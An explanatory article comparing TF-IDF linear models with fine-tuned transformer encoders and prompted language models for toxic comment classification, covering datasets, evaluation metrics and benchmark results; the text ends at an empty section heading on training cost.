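# Toxic comment classification: fine-tuned transformers against TF-IDF linear models, and the subgroup errors that overall accuracy hides

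## What is toxic comment classification, and how do the two kinds of model work?

Toxic comment classification is the task of deciding from its text whether an online comment is abusive enough for a website to act on. A toxic comment is usually defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. A classifier takes the text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The website sets a threshold and hides, flags or sends to a moderator any comment that scores above it. Classifiers learn from comments that human raters have labelled, so in practice "toxic" means toxic in those raters' judgement, and raters often disagree.

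Much toxic comment classification has used one of two kinds of model. The older kind, the TF-IDF linear model, counts the words in a comment, weights each count by how rare the word is, and combines the weighted counts into a toxicity score. The other kind, the fine-tuned encoder, is a neural network such as Google's BERT that first learns general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text and then trains further on labelled comments.

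### Who uses these classifiers

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that other software calls over the internet. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb built it into their comment systems. The New York Times uses the scores in a moderation tool that Jigsaw describes as assisting human reviewers, not replacing them.

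Researchers also relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers about it or using it. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of these papers, used it to measure the tone of online discussion in 50, to filter language models' training text in 29, and to score language models' output in 61. The other 18 papers were critiques.

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says service will end on 31 December. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage and quota requests in February and offers no help with migration. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. On the support forum for Discourse, a discussion-board program, operators who relied on Perspective are advising one another to use general language models instead.

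Hartmann and colleagues discuss other classifiers: Detoxify, an open classifier that its makers trained on Jigsaw's public datasets; OpenAI's moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories; and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models that take a written policy along with the text. Detoxify learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to raters require only one of the two. A comment can therefore be labeled toxic for rudeness that would drive nobody out of the conversation.

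### Three datasets

Studies of toxic comment classification often use three public datasets. The Wikipedia and Twitter counts below come from *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018). The size and base rate of Civil Comments come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The base rate is the share of comments with the label in question.

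| Dataset | Source of the comments | Size | Labels | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | Discussion pages of English Wikipedia | 223,549 | Six yes/no labels, by majority of raters | 9.6% toxic |
| Civil Comments | About 50 English-language news sites, 2015–2017 | 1,804,875 | Fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic | 8.0% toxic |
| Davidson tweets | Tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon | 24,783 | Hate speech, offensive, or neither | 77.4% offensive, 5.8% hate speech |

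Jigsaw released the Wikipedia set for a challenge that ran into 2018 on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. The six labels are toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate, and one comment can carry several. Some labels are much more common than others, with 21,384 comments labelled toxic and only 689 labelled as threats. Van Aken and colleagues count 22,468 comments with at least one label, so about a thousand have another label, such as obscene or insult, without being labelled toxic.

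The Kaggle set's 9.6% base rate probably reflects, in part, oversampling of comments likely to be toxic, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of toxic comments on Wikipedia. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes this kind of sampling in a related dataset on personal attacks, drawn from the same talk pages and labeled by at least ten raters per comment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, which was too few to train on comfortably. The dataset therefore also includes 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of those, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the overall rate to 11.7%.

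Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, it left its public comments as an open archive, and Jigsaw had crowd workers rate them as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". According to TensorFlow, the raters did not see the comment that each text replied to. The dataset records the fraction of raters who found each comment toxic, so anyone who needs a yes/no label has to choose a threshold, commonly one half. The 1.8 million comments in the table are the training portion. The validation and test portions have 97,320 comments each, which brings the total to about two million.

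About 450,000 of the comments also carry labels for the identities they mention, by gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. These labels describe the comment's content, not its author. People assigned them, so they cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for fixed identity terms would miss. Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of the identity-labelled comments so that raters would see identity content often, which means these comments are not a random sample.

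The tweets come from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech compiled by internet users, and collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets containing a lexicon term and had three or more crowd workers sort each one. Because of this sampling, offensive tweets are the large majority and harmless ones only about 17%, the reverse of the usual balance. The labels also mean something different from "toxic". Much of the offensive class is everyday swearing or quoted rap lyrics, which they wanted to keep separate from hate speech. Scores on this dataset are therefore not comparable with scores on the other two.

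### The TF-IDF linear model, step by step

The model first cuts a comment into tokens, which are usually lower-case words. It can also use n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring tokens. A two-word n-gram, such as "shut up", is called a bigram. Character n-grams are runs of letters. The three-letter runs in "stupid" are stu, tup, upi and pid. The misspelling "stuupid" shares three of those four, but a model that counts whole words can't use "stuupid" unless that exact spelling occurred in training. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect that character n-grams suit online abuse because they tolerate odd spelling, as people often misspell expletives, by accident or to get past filters.

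Each distinct term in the training comments becomes one position in a long list of numbers, a vector. The value at that position is the term's TF-IDF weight, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". In its textbook form, for a term $t$ in a comment $d$,

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the comment, $N$ is the number of training comments and df is the number of them that contain the term. A word that occurs in every comment gets a weight of zero, because $\ln 1 = 0$. Software packages vary the recipe a little, for example by adding 1 to the counts and rescaling each comment to the same length.

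Take a training set of just three comments: "You are wrong, not stupid", "You are stupid, not wrong" and "Thank you, thank you".

| | you | are | wrong | not | stupid | thank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments containing the word | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ln(3/df) | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| "You are wrong, not stupid" | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| "You are stupid, not wrong" | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
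| "Thank you, thank you" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.197 |

The largest number in the table belongs to "thank", which is rare here and occurs twice in its comment. TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is and has nothing to do with toxicity. The labels come in only at the next step, logistic regression, which gives each term a weight $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

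$$z = b + \sum_t w_t \, x_t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the term's TF-IDF value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −2 and the weights are 5 for "stupid", 1 for "wrong", −1 for "thank" and 0 for the rest. The thank-you comment has $z = -2 - 2.197 = -4.197$, which gives a probability of about 0.015. "You are stupid, not wrong" and "You are wrong, not stupid" both have $z = -2 + 6 \times 0.405 = 0.43$, which gives 0.61. Single-word counts don't record word order, so the two comments have identical rows and no choice of weights can give them different scores.

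Training means finding the weights that make the labels most probable. For a comment with label $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), the penalty is the cross-entropy, $-[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$, and the algorithm minimises its average over all comments. With tens or hundreds of thousands of terms, a word that happens to occur in two toxic comments could get a very large weight, so practitioners add a further penalty on large weights (regularisation). A linear support vector machine (linear SVM) also adds up weighted terms from the same vectors, but it trains with a different penalty and returns a distance from the boundary between the classes instead of a probability.

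The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built for their tweets is a working example. They lowercased the text, reduced words to their stems and weighted every sequence of one to three words by TF-IDF. They added part-of-speech patterns, readability and sentiment scores, and counts of hashtags, mentions and links. Then they trained one logistic regression per class and gave each tweet the class with the highest probability. One advantage of such a model is that anyone can inspect it to see which terms raise a score.

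### The fine-tuned encoder, step by step

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT (*BERT*, 2018), the standard example of an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors that represent its meaning. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words are single tokens and rarer ones break into parts, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". An unfamiliar or misspelled insult also breaks into known pieces instead of being dropped. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers. Part of that vector encodes the token's position in the text, which gives the model information about word order.

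The vectors then pass through twelve layers, and the central operation in each layer is attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones, by convention the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. For token $i$ it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}$$

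where $m$ is the length of the key vectors. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these shares. A token thereby takes in information from whichever other tokens match its query, before it or after it, near or far. BERT-base runs twelve such comparisons side by side in each layer, and after a few layers the vector for a word depends on the whole sentence around it.

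BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, which it first learns by pretraining on unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues used 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict the originals. They replaced the picked token with a blank marker 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the other 10%. If "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", for example, the network usually gets "my dog is" and a blank, but sometimes gets "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. Nothing in the input marks which visible words are original, so training pushes the network to keep a context-dependent representation of every word. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another, a task that later encoders dropped. Pretraining took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips,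 but anyone can download the result instead of repeating the process.

To turn the pretrained network into a toxicity classifier, a developer adds one layer. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the final vector at that marker, which has 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the text. The new layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and converts the result into probabilities. With two classes, it has 1,536 new weights and performs the same calculation as logistic regression. The last step is therefore a linear classifier, like the older model, but it uses 768 learned features instead of word counts. When a comment can have several labels at once, as in the Wikipedia set, each label usually gets its own logistic output and threshold, as *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) describes.

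Fine-tuning then trains the whole network on the labelled comments, updating both the old parameters and the new ones. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes over the data, with small parameter updates. Each of their fine-tuning runs could be done in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU.

Both an encoder and a linear model with bigrams can distinguish the two comments from the worked example, "You are wrong, not stupid" and "You are stupid, not wrong". In the encoder, the vector for "stupid" can take in information from the neighbouring "not" in the first comment and the neighbouring "are" in the second, so the summaries of the two comments differ and the last layer can score them differently. In the linear model, the bigrams "not stupid" and "are stupid" are separate terms, each with its own weight.

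A bigram helps only if it appeared in training often enough for the model to learn a reasonable weight for it, and it covers only two adjacent words. In "you are not, whatever they tell you here, stupid", five words separate "not" from "stupid", and no n-gram of practical length spans them. Attention can connect them directly, though whether a fine-tuned encoder does so depends on its training. Experiments are needed to show how often classifying real comments correctly depends on such constructions.

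The encoder also has a length limit, which word counts lack. BERT learned position vectors for only 512 tokens, so developers cut longer comments short or score them in pieces. The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the length, because every token attends to every other. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an even shorter limit that its documentation did not mention. A classifier that cuts comments short can miss abuse in the last paragraph of a long one.

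Later encoders keep the same basic design. According to Scherp and colleagues, RoBERTa improves the pretraining, DistilBERT cuts the parameters by 40% for speed, and DeBERTa handles the position and content of words separately. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) released ModernBERT, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They note that many production systems still ran on older encoders, quite often the original BERT.

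### Measuring the errors

In this invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 comments, 100 of which raters labeled toxic, and the website flags every comment that scores above a threshold of 0.5. A confusion matrix compares the raters' labels with the classifier's decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Non-toxic | 30 | 870 | 900 |

Now suppose the website lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the classifier catches 80 of the toxic comments but also flags 90 harmless ones. The common measures are as follows.

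| Measure | Meaning | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all comments with the right decision | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| Recall | Share of toxic comments that the classifier flags | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | 3.3% | 10.0% |
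| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of toxic comments missed | 40.0% | 20.0% |

Both columns describe the same model, and changing only the threshold changed every measure. Which threshold is better depends on whether missed abuse or wrongly flagged comments harm the website more. Accuracy is a poor guide to that choice, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90%, more than this model scores at a threshold of 0.3. FPR and precision are also easy to confuse. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only one in thirty harmless comments, yet a third of the comments it flags are harmless, because harmless comments greatly outnumber toxic ones.

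F1 needs particular care because papers report several versions of it. The 0.63 in the table is the F1 of the toxic class. For the same 1,000 decisions, the F1 of the non-toxic class is 0.96, the plain average of the two (the macro-average) is 0.80, and the average weighted by class size is 0.93. Van Aken and colleagues report the macro-average over the dataset's classes, and on the Wikipedia comments they first search for the threshold that gives each label its best F1.

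The meaning of a toxicity score depends on the model's training labels and on the share of comments assumed to be toxic, so a threshold chosen for one model cannot safely be reused for another. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that a model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would object, while a model trained on the fraction of raters who object estimates that fraction. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores are based on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a real site would be toxic.

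AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, but a website can still choose the wrong one. Since AUC can be computed from any set of toxic and non-toxic comments, it also works on selected slices of a test set, which is how Borkan and colleagues construct their measures for identity subgroups.

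## How much better do fine-tuned transformers score than TF-IDF linear models?

On large English datasets, a fine-tuned encoder usually scores slightly higher than a well-tuned linear model. The difference is about 0.004 of AUC on the Wikipedia comments from the 2018 Kaggle challenge, and 0.007 of F1 on a collection of 100,000 tweets. On one balanced sample of Civil Comments, logistic regression scored slightly higher than a plain fine-tuned BERT. The encoder's lead seems to be larger when both models train on only a few thousand labelled comments, though it is hard to tell how much larger.

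The table below compares models where both sides appear competently trained. The first two rows come from van Aken and colleagues, who wrote just before BERT appeared. Their best neural model was a recurrent network, which reads a comment one word at a time and updates a running summary. The Kaggle row combines scores from a blog post, *Kaggle* (2018), by a contestant whose team finished in the top 1%, with later results for single transformers on the same challenge, reported by Hanu and Thewlis, who built Detoxify. Bonetti, Martínez-Sober and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison between Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, merged nine public collections of tweets. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, drew 30,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic.

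| Source | Dataset and split | Linear model | Neural model | Measure | Linear | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Aken and colleagues | Wikipedia comments, held-out test set | Logistic regression, character n-grams | Recurrent network with attention | Macro-F1 / AUC | 0.776 / 0.975 | 0.783 / 0.983 |
| van Aken and colleagues | Davidson tweets, held-out test set | Logistic regression, character n-grams | Recurrent network with attention | Macro-F1 / AUC | 0.764 / 0.937 | 0.791 / 0.958 |
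| *Kaggle*; Hanu and Thewlis | Wikipedia comments, challenge test set | Tuned NB-SVM | BERT (Detoxify) | Mean AUC over six labels | 0.9821 | 0.9864 |
| Bonetti and colleagues | 100,105 tweets; 30% test for the linear model, 15% for the encoder | Logistic regression, words | BERTweet | F1, toxic class | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Balanced Civil Comments; 14,000 for training, the rest for testing | Logistic regression, one- and two-word n-grams | BERT | Macro-F1 | 0.826 | 0.813 |

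### Before BERT

Van Aken and colleagues trained ten neural network variants and two logistic regressions, one on word n-grams and one on character n-grams. On the Wikipedia comments, the character n-gram model matched or beat six of the ten networks on F1. It had a lower AUC than all ten, so the networks ranked comments a little better even when F1 was the same. On the tweets, it scored lower than all ten on both measures.

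The kind of n-gram mattered a good deal. On the Wikipedia comments, switching logistic regression from word to character n-grams raised F1 by 0.029 from 0.747, a gain about four times the remaining gap to the best network. On the tweets, the same switch raised F1 by 0.018 and left a gap of 0.027. Testing only word n-grams would have made the neural advantage on Wikipedia look much bigger.

The linear model also did about as well as the neural networks on "threat", the rarest Wikipedia label. The character model had an F1 of 0.74, against 0.71 for the best recurrent network and 0.73 for the better of two convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of neighbouring words. With so few threats, differences of this size could easily be chance. Still, a network with far more parameters might be expected to need more examples, and threats probably use a fairly small set of phrases that n-grams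 can pick up. On the rare "hate speech" label in the tweets, the character model scored 0.51, between the best overall network at 0.49 and another recurrent network at 0.54.

The linear and neural models did not make the same mistakes. The correlation between the character model's predictions and those of the best network averaged 0.84 over all six Wikipedia labels, but was only 0.67 on threats. To exploit these differences, Van Aken and colleagues trained another model to combine all the predictions, which raised the Wikipedia F1 to 0.791. A linear model can therefore be worth keeping alongside a neural one.

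### The gap with fine-tuned encoders

The linear model in the Kaggle row is an NB-SVM. It multiplies each term's value by a number that reflects how much more common the term is in toxic comments than in others, then fits an ordinary linear classifier. A public version by Jeremy Howard scored 0.9770 on the public part of the test set. According to *Kaggle*, extra text cleaning and tuning raised that to 0.9813, a gain of 0.0043. The tuned model scored 0.9821 on the private part, and Detoxify's BERT scored 0.0043 higher, so cleaning and tuning improved the score about as much as replacing the tuned model with BERT would.

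At these AUCs, the linear model misorders about 1.8% of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, and BERT about 1.4%, so BERT removes roughly a quarter of the ordering mistakes. The improvement is real but small, given how differently the two models work. Hanu and Thewlis also trained a smaller model based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which scored 0.9828, almost the same as the NB-SVM.

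BERT did not clearly beat the older neural networks on this data either. The best single recurrent network in the competition had already reached about 0.9869. A more heavily tuned encoder might have done better, since Hanu and Thewlis were building a general-purpose library rather than competing. The recurrent networks also had some pretraining, because contestants gave them word vectors learned from large text collections.

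Competition rankings make these differences look bigger than they are. The winning entry, which combined many models, scored 0.9885. The blogger's team averaged two combinations of about 35 models, scored 0.9872 and finished in the top 1% of more than 4,500 teams. In *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues report a score of 0.9858, which placed 1,074th. About a thousand places separated these last two entries, though their scores differed by only 0.0014. Mulyukov and Sheng's team had scored 0.9031 with its first TF-IDF logistic regression, so a careless linear baseline can lose far more than a better choice of model gains.

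Bonetti and colleagues found a similarly small gap on tweets. They fine-tuned BERTweet, which has BERT's architecture and was pretrained on 850 million English tweets. It beat their best logistic regression, which used only the presence of each word because that worked better than TF-IDF weighting, by 0.007 in F1. When they retrained the logistic regression on 50 random splits, its scores varied only in the third decimal place, so BERTweet's lead is probably real. BERTweet's accuracy was 92.4%, and the logistic regression's was 92.1%. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, trained on compressed TF-IDF vectors, reached 92.5%.

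Logistic regression missed 12% of the toxic tweets and BERTweet missed 8%, but 9% of the tweets BERTweet flagged were harmless, compared with 6% for logistic regression. Moving the classification threshold might remove much of this difference. When Bonetti and colleagues kept BERTweet's pretrained weights fixed and trained only a new output network on top, F1 fell to 0.800, far below logistic regression's score. Most of the encoder's value here came from adapting the whole network to the task, so a developer who skips that step to save computing time could end up with a worse classifier than logistic regression on word counts.

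The Civil Comments row is the exception, and its test set was deliberately hard. Xiang and colleagues chose more than half of the non-toxic comments because they contained words that often occur in toxic ones, such as "stupid" or "troll". Plain BERT caught 96% of the toxic comments in this test but wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless ones. Logistic regression caught 82% and wrongly flagged 17%. Logistic regression has a slightly higher macro-F1, but the two models struck different balances between catching toxic comments and wrongly flagging harmless ones. Without an AUC, it is impossible to tell which ranked the comments better, so this row doesn't show that BERT is the weaker model. It does show that a standard fine-tuned encoder can rely heavily on charged words, even with 14,000 training comments that include plenty of counterexamples.

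Xiang and colleagues then trained a BERT model on word labels as well as comment labels. For some of the toxic training comments, raters had marked the words that made them toxic. The model scores every word piece and uses the highest score as the score for the whole comment. Its macro-F1 was 0.891, which is 0.065 higher than logistic regression's. It caught 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless ones, and both rates were better than logistic regression's. Logistic regression was not trained on the word labels, so the lead in macro-F1 reflects better labels as well as a better model.

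The gap may be larger on Wikipedia comments when measured by F1 instead of AUC. In *Towards Non-Toxic Landscapes*, D'Sa, Illina and Fohr (2019) fine-tuned BERT on an earlier Wikipedia dataset with a single toxicity label and got an F1 of 0.782, compared with 0.748 for the best recurrent network that didn't use BERT. They trained no linear model, but van Aken and colleagues had found character n-grams only 0.007 behind the best recurrent network on Wikipedia comments. Adding the two gaps gives roughly 0.04, a crude estimate because the two studies used different labels and averaged F1 differently. It still suggests that the 0.007 gap found on tweets may not hold for longer comments.

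### A shared task with little training data

DETOXIS, a 2021 shared task, asked teams to find toxic comments under Spanish news articles about immigration. The organisers gave every team the same 3,463 training comments, a third of them toxic, and scored their predictions on a hidden test set of 891. Magnossão de Paula and Schlicht (2021), in *AI-UPV at IberLEF-2021 DETOXIS task*, came third with BETO, a BERT model pretrained on Spanish text. It had an F1 of 0.600 on the test set, compared with 0.184 for the organisers' bag-of-words baseline, a classifier based on word counts.

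That gap overstates the transformer's advantage. Random guessing scored an F1 of 0.376 on the same test, twice the word-count baseline's score. When a classifier scores below random guessing on F1, it is usually because it flags very few comments, which depends more on its decision threshold than on what it has learned.

Magnossão de Paula and Schlicht's own cross-validation on the training set is more informative. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and holds back each part in turn for scoring.

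| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.697 | 0.559 | 0.684 | 0.601 |
| Naive Bayes, word counts | 0.580 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.536 |
| Logistic regression, word counts | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.402 | 0.468 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.203 | 0.304 |

The TF-IDF model is only three points less accurate than BETO, but its F1 is less than half as high because it catches just a fifth of the toxic comments. A lower threshold would have caught more. Magnossão de Paula and Schlicht tried five algorithms for fitting the logistic regression, but these mostly produce the same solution. They did not report tuning the threshold or the penalty on large weights, and they used no character n-grams. For the BERT models, they varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the training data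 and method of summarising the output.

BETO's lead seems real. It beats word-count logistic regression on both precision and recall, so the threshold can't fully explain the difference. A larger lead would also make sense on a dataset this small. With about 1,100 toxic comments, most insulting words appear only a few times, and the linear model can learn about them only from this dataset, whereas BETO was pretrained on three billion tokens of Spanish. The language of pretraining also mattered, since BETO did better than a BERT model pretrained on 102 languages. But DETOXIS differs from the datasets in the first table in language and topic as well as size, so we can't tell from it how much of the lead is due to scarce data.

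Pretraining helps most in languages with plenty of text to pretrain on, and many languages have little. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) still uses TF-IDF logistic regression to detect toxic sentences in these two African languages, which have limited data. It reports strong detection with few false alarms, and lists the words with the largest weights so that speakers can check them.

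### Which comments make the difference

The encoder should do better on comments in which an abusive word does no harm, such as a quoted insult or a request to stop using one, because it can take the surrounding words into account. D'Sa and colleagues tested how far models depend on single words by adding one swear word to the end of every test comment. With older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence, the model then labelled as toxic 88% of the harmless comments it had previously classified correctly. With BERT's context-dependent vectors, the figure was 38%. They tested recurrent networks fed with each kind of vector rather than a fully fine-tuned BERT, so the comparison isolates the effect of the vectors.

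Thirty-eight percent is still a lot, and full fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, a post by Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, reports that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". D'Sa and colleagues' fine-tuned model also misclassified comments praising people for standing up to bullies. So on quotation and harmless swearing, encoders can do better than word counts but often behave much like them.

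Insults without swear words are difficult for both kinds of model. Unitary reports that its model correctly gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 91%, although every word is ordinary and a single-word model would have little evidence to use. The toxic comments in the DETOXIS training data include a sarcastic remark about immigrants, "Vienen a pagarnos las pensiones" ("They're coming to pay our pensions"), whose vocabulary shows no sign of toxicity. Xiang and colleagues found that even their improved BERT missed a comment accusing the political left of lacking "the mental capacity to reason". In van Aken and colleagues' sample of toxic Wikipedia comments that the combined model missed, half contained no common swear word.

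Negation probably explains less of the gap than one might expect from how the models work. Xiang and colleagues compared explanations from logistic regression and their improved BERT, and found that both did poorly on comments whose toxicity depended on a negation, among others. How much negation contributes is unknown, because none of the comparisons above includes a count of such comments.

The kind of linear model matters for disguised spelling. Xiang and colleagues' logistic regression used whole words reduced to their dictionary form, so it lost the word fragments that BERT keeps. Those fragments can also mislead BERT. The improved BERT gave the ending of the misspelled word "magnificient" a toxicity score of 0.979, apparently because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end the same way. It still missed spellings such as "I.d.i.o.t.s".

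Character n-grams recover much of the same information with little computation. *Toxic Comments Classifier*, a student project by Ramaprasad, Raghavan and Shreekumar, measured this step by step on a different split of the Kaggle data. Under cross-validation, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.9818 with single words, 0.9842 with runs of two to four characters, and 0.9851 with both. An NB-SVM using both kinds of feature reached 0.9867. These scores can't be compared directly with the leaderboard figures, because the competition's test comments differed somewhat from its training comments. But within the project, adding characters and reweighting the terms raised AUC by 0.0049, slightly more than BERT's lead over the tuned NB-SVM in the competition. For open insults and common misspellings, which make up much of the Wikipedia data, character n-grams give most of the improvement that a transformer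 would.

### Comments from another site

The comments on a website that installs a ready-made classifier rarely resemble the classifier's training data. In *Generalizability of Abusive Language Detection Models on Homogeneous German Datasets*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier work as showing that abuse detectors do well on the dataset they were trained on but have difficulty with others. Unitary gives the same warning about Detoxify, which it tested mostly on the Jigsaw competitions' test sets.

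There are reasons to expect the encoder to cope better with new data. A linear model has no weight for an insult that never occurred in its training comments. The word probably did occur in the encoder's pretraining data, so the encoder may represent it similarly to insults in its training comments. The test by Xiang and colleagues fits this expectation. They applied the improved BERT, trained only on Civil Comments, to 860 tweets from OLID, a dataset of posts that raters labelled as offensive or not.

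| Model | Trained on | Macro-F1 on OLID tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | OLID | 0.69 |
| Recurrent network | OLID | 0.75 |
| Improved BERT | Civil Comments | 0.77 |
| BERT | OLID | 0.83 |

The encoder trained on news comments did better on tweets than a linear model trained on tweets. With 860 test tweets, its lead over the SVM is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the recurrent network could be. The comparison was not fair, because the SVM was a published baseline built by others, while the improved BERT had learned from the marked words. Xiang and colleagues also did not test their own logistic regression, trained on Civil Comments, on the tweets, which would have been the direct comparison. The encoder's advantage therefore seems to carry over to a different site, but none of these studies measured how much of it remains.

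Moving a model to a different site also lowers its score, and using a better model may not prevent this. The transferred BERT scored 0.06 lower than a BERT trained on OLID. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliar language, and some because "offensive" in one dataset does not mean quite the same as "toxic" in the other. Training on a few thousand comments labelled under the site's own rules would address both problems and help either kind of model.

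### Prompted language models

Since about 2023, a third option has been to describe the rule to a large language model and ask it to judge each comment, without further training. In comparisons from 2025, fine-tuned encoders and prompted models scored fairly close to each other.

*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) has the most direct comparison in English. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa detected toxicity slightly better than larger language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two sizes of Llama. The larger models all performed about equally well, except the smaller Llama. Perspective API did no better than chance on the same comments, which were selected and labelled under a different definition of toxicity from its own. In French, *ToxiFrench* (2025) also found that small models could match or beat much larger ones. Fine-tuning substantially improved the accuracy of CamemBERT, a French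 relative of BERT. Most of the models tested tended to label harmless comments toxic.

In a Persian comparison, by contrast, GPT-3.5 beat the encoder baseline, ParsBERT, but only with one of two ways of asking. In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025), GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of 67 to 70 when it saw one to three examples and answered yes or no separately for violence, vulgarity and hate, compared with 57 for ParsBERT. When GPT-3.5 had to choose among the categories in one go, its average dropped to between 51 and 55. ParsBERT was better at spotting vulgar comments in both cases, apparently because GPT-3.5 missed most of them.

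*Moderating Harm* (2025) reports higher scores for prompted models on 5,080 YouTube comments, with a macro-F1 of 0.863 for GPT-4.1, 0.818 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.808 for Claude 3 Opus. The paper lists these beside a score of 0.674 for a fine-tuned BERT, but that score comes from a different dataset, and the paper warns against comparing them directly. Claude raised few false alarms and Gemini caught the most abuse, so a site could choose between them based on which kind of error matters more to it.

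Much stronger models have since replaced all the language models named here, so these results probably understate what prompting can do now. Encoders have changed less, but researchers still use them. *ToxiREX* (2026) fine-tunes EuroBERT, a 2025 encoder, and the older XLM-RoBERTa as baselines alongside GPT-4o. The encoder reads a whole thread of comments, with a special marker after each, and classifies each comment from the vector at its marker. This gives it the context that the datasets in the first table leave out. *ToxiTrace* (2026) builds on a Chinese RoBERTa, which it compares with prompted and fine-tuned language models, and reaches F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.85 on two Chinese datasets.

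A better language model will not necessarily score much higher on these tests. Fine-tuning trains an encoder to reproduce the labels of a particular group of raters, including their quirks. A prompted model is given only the written rule, so it can score lower because it applies the rule more consistently than the raters did. But if a site changes its rule, it can edit a prompt in minutes, while an encoder needs newly labelled comments.

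### Training time, speed and cost

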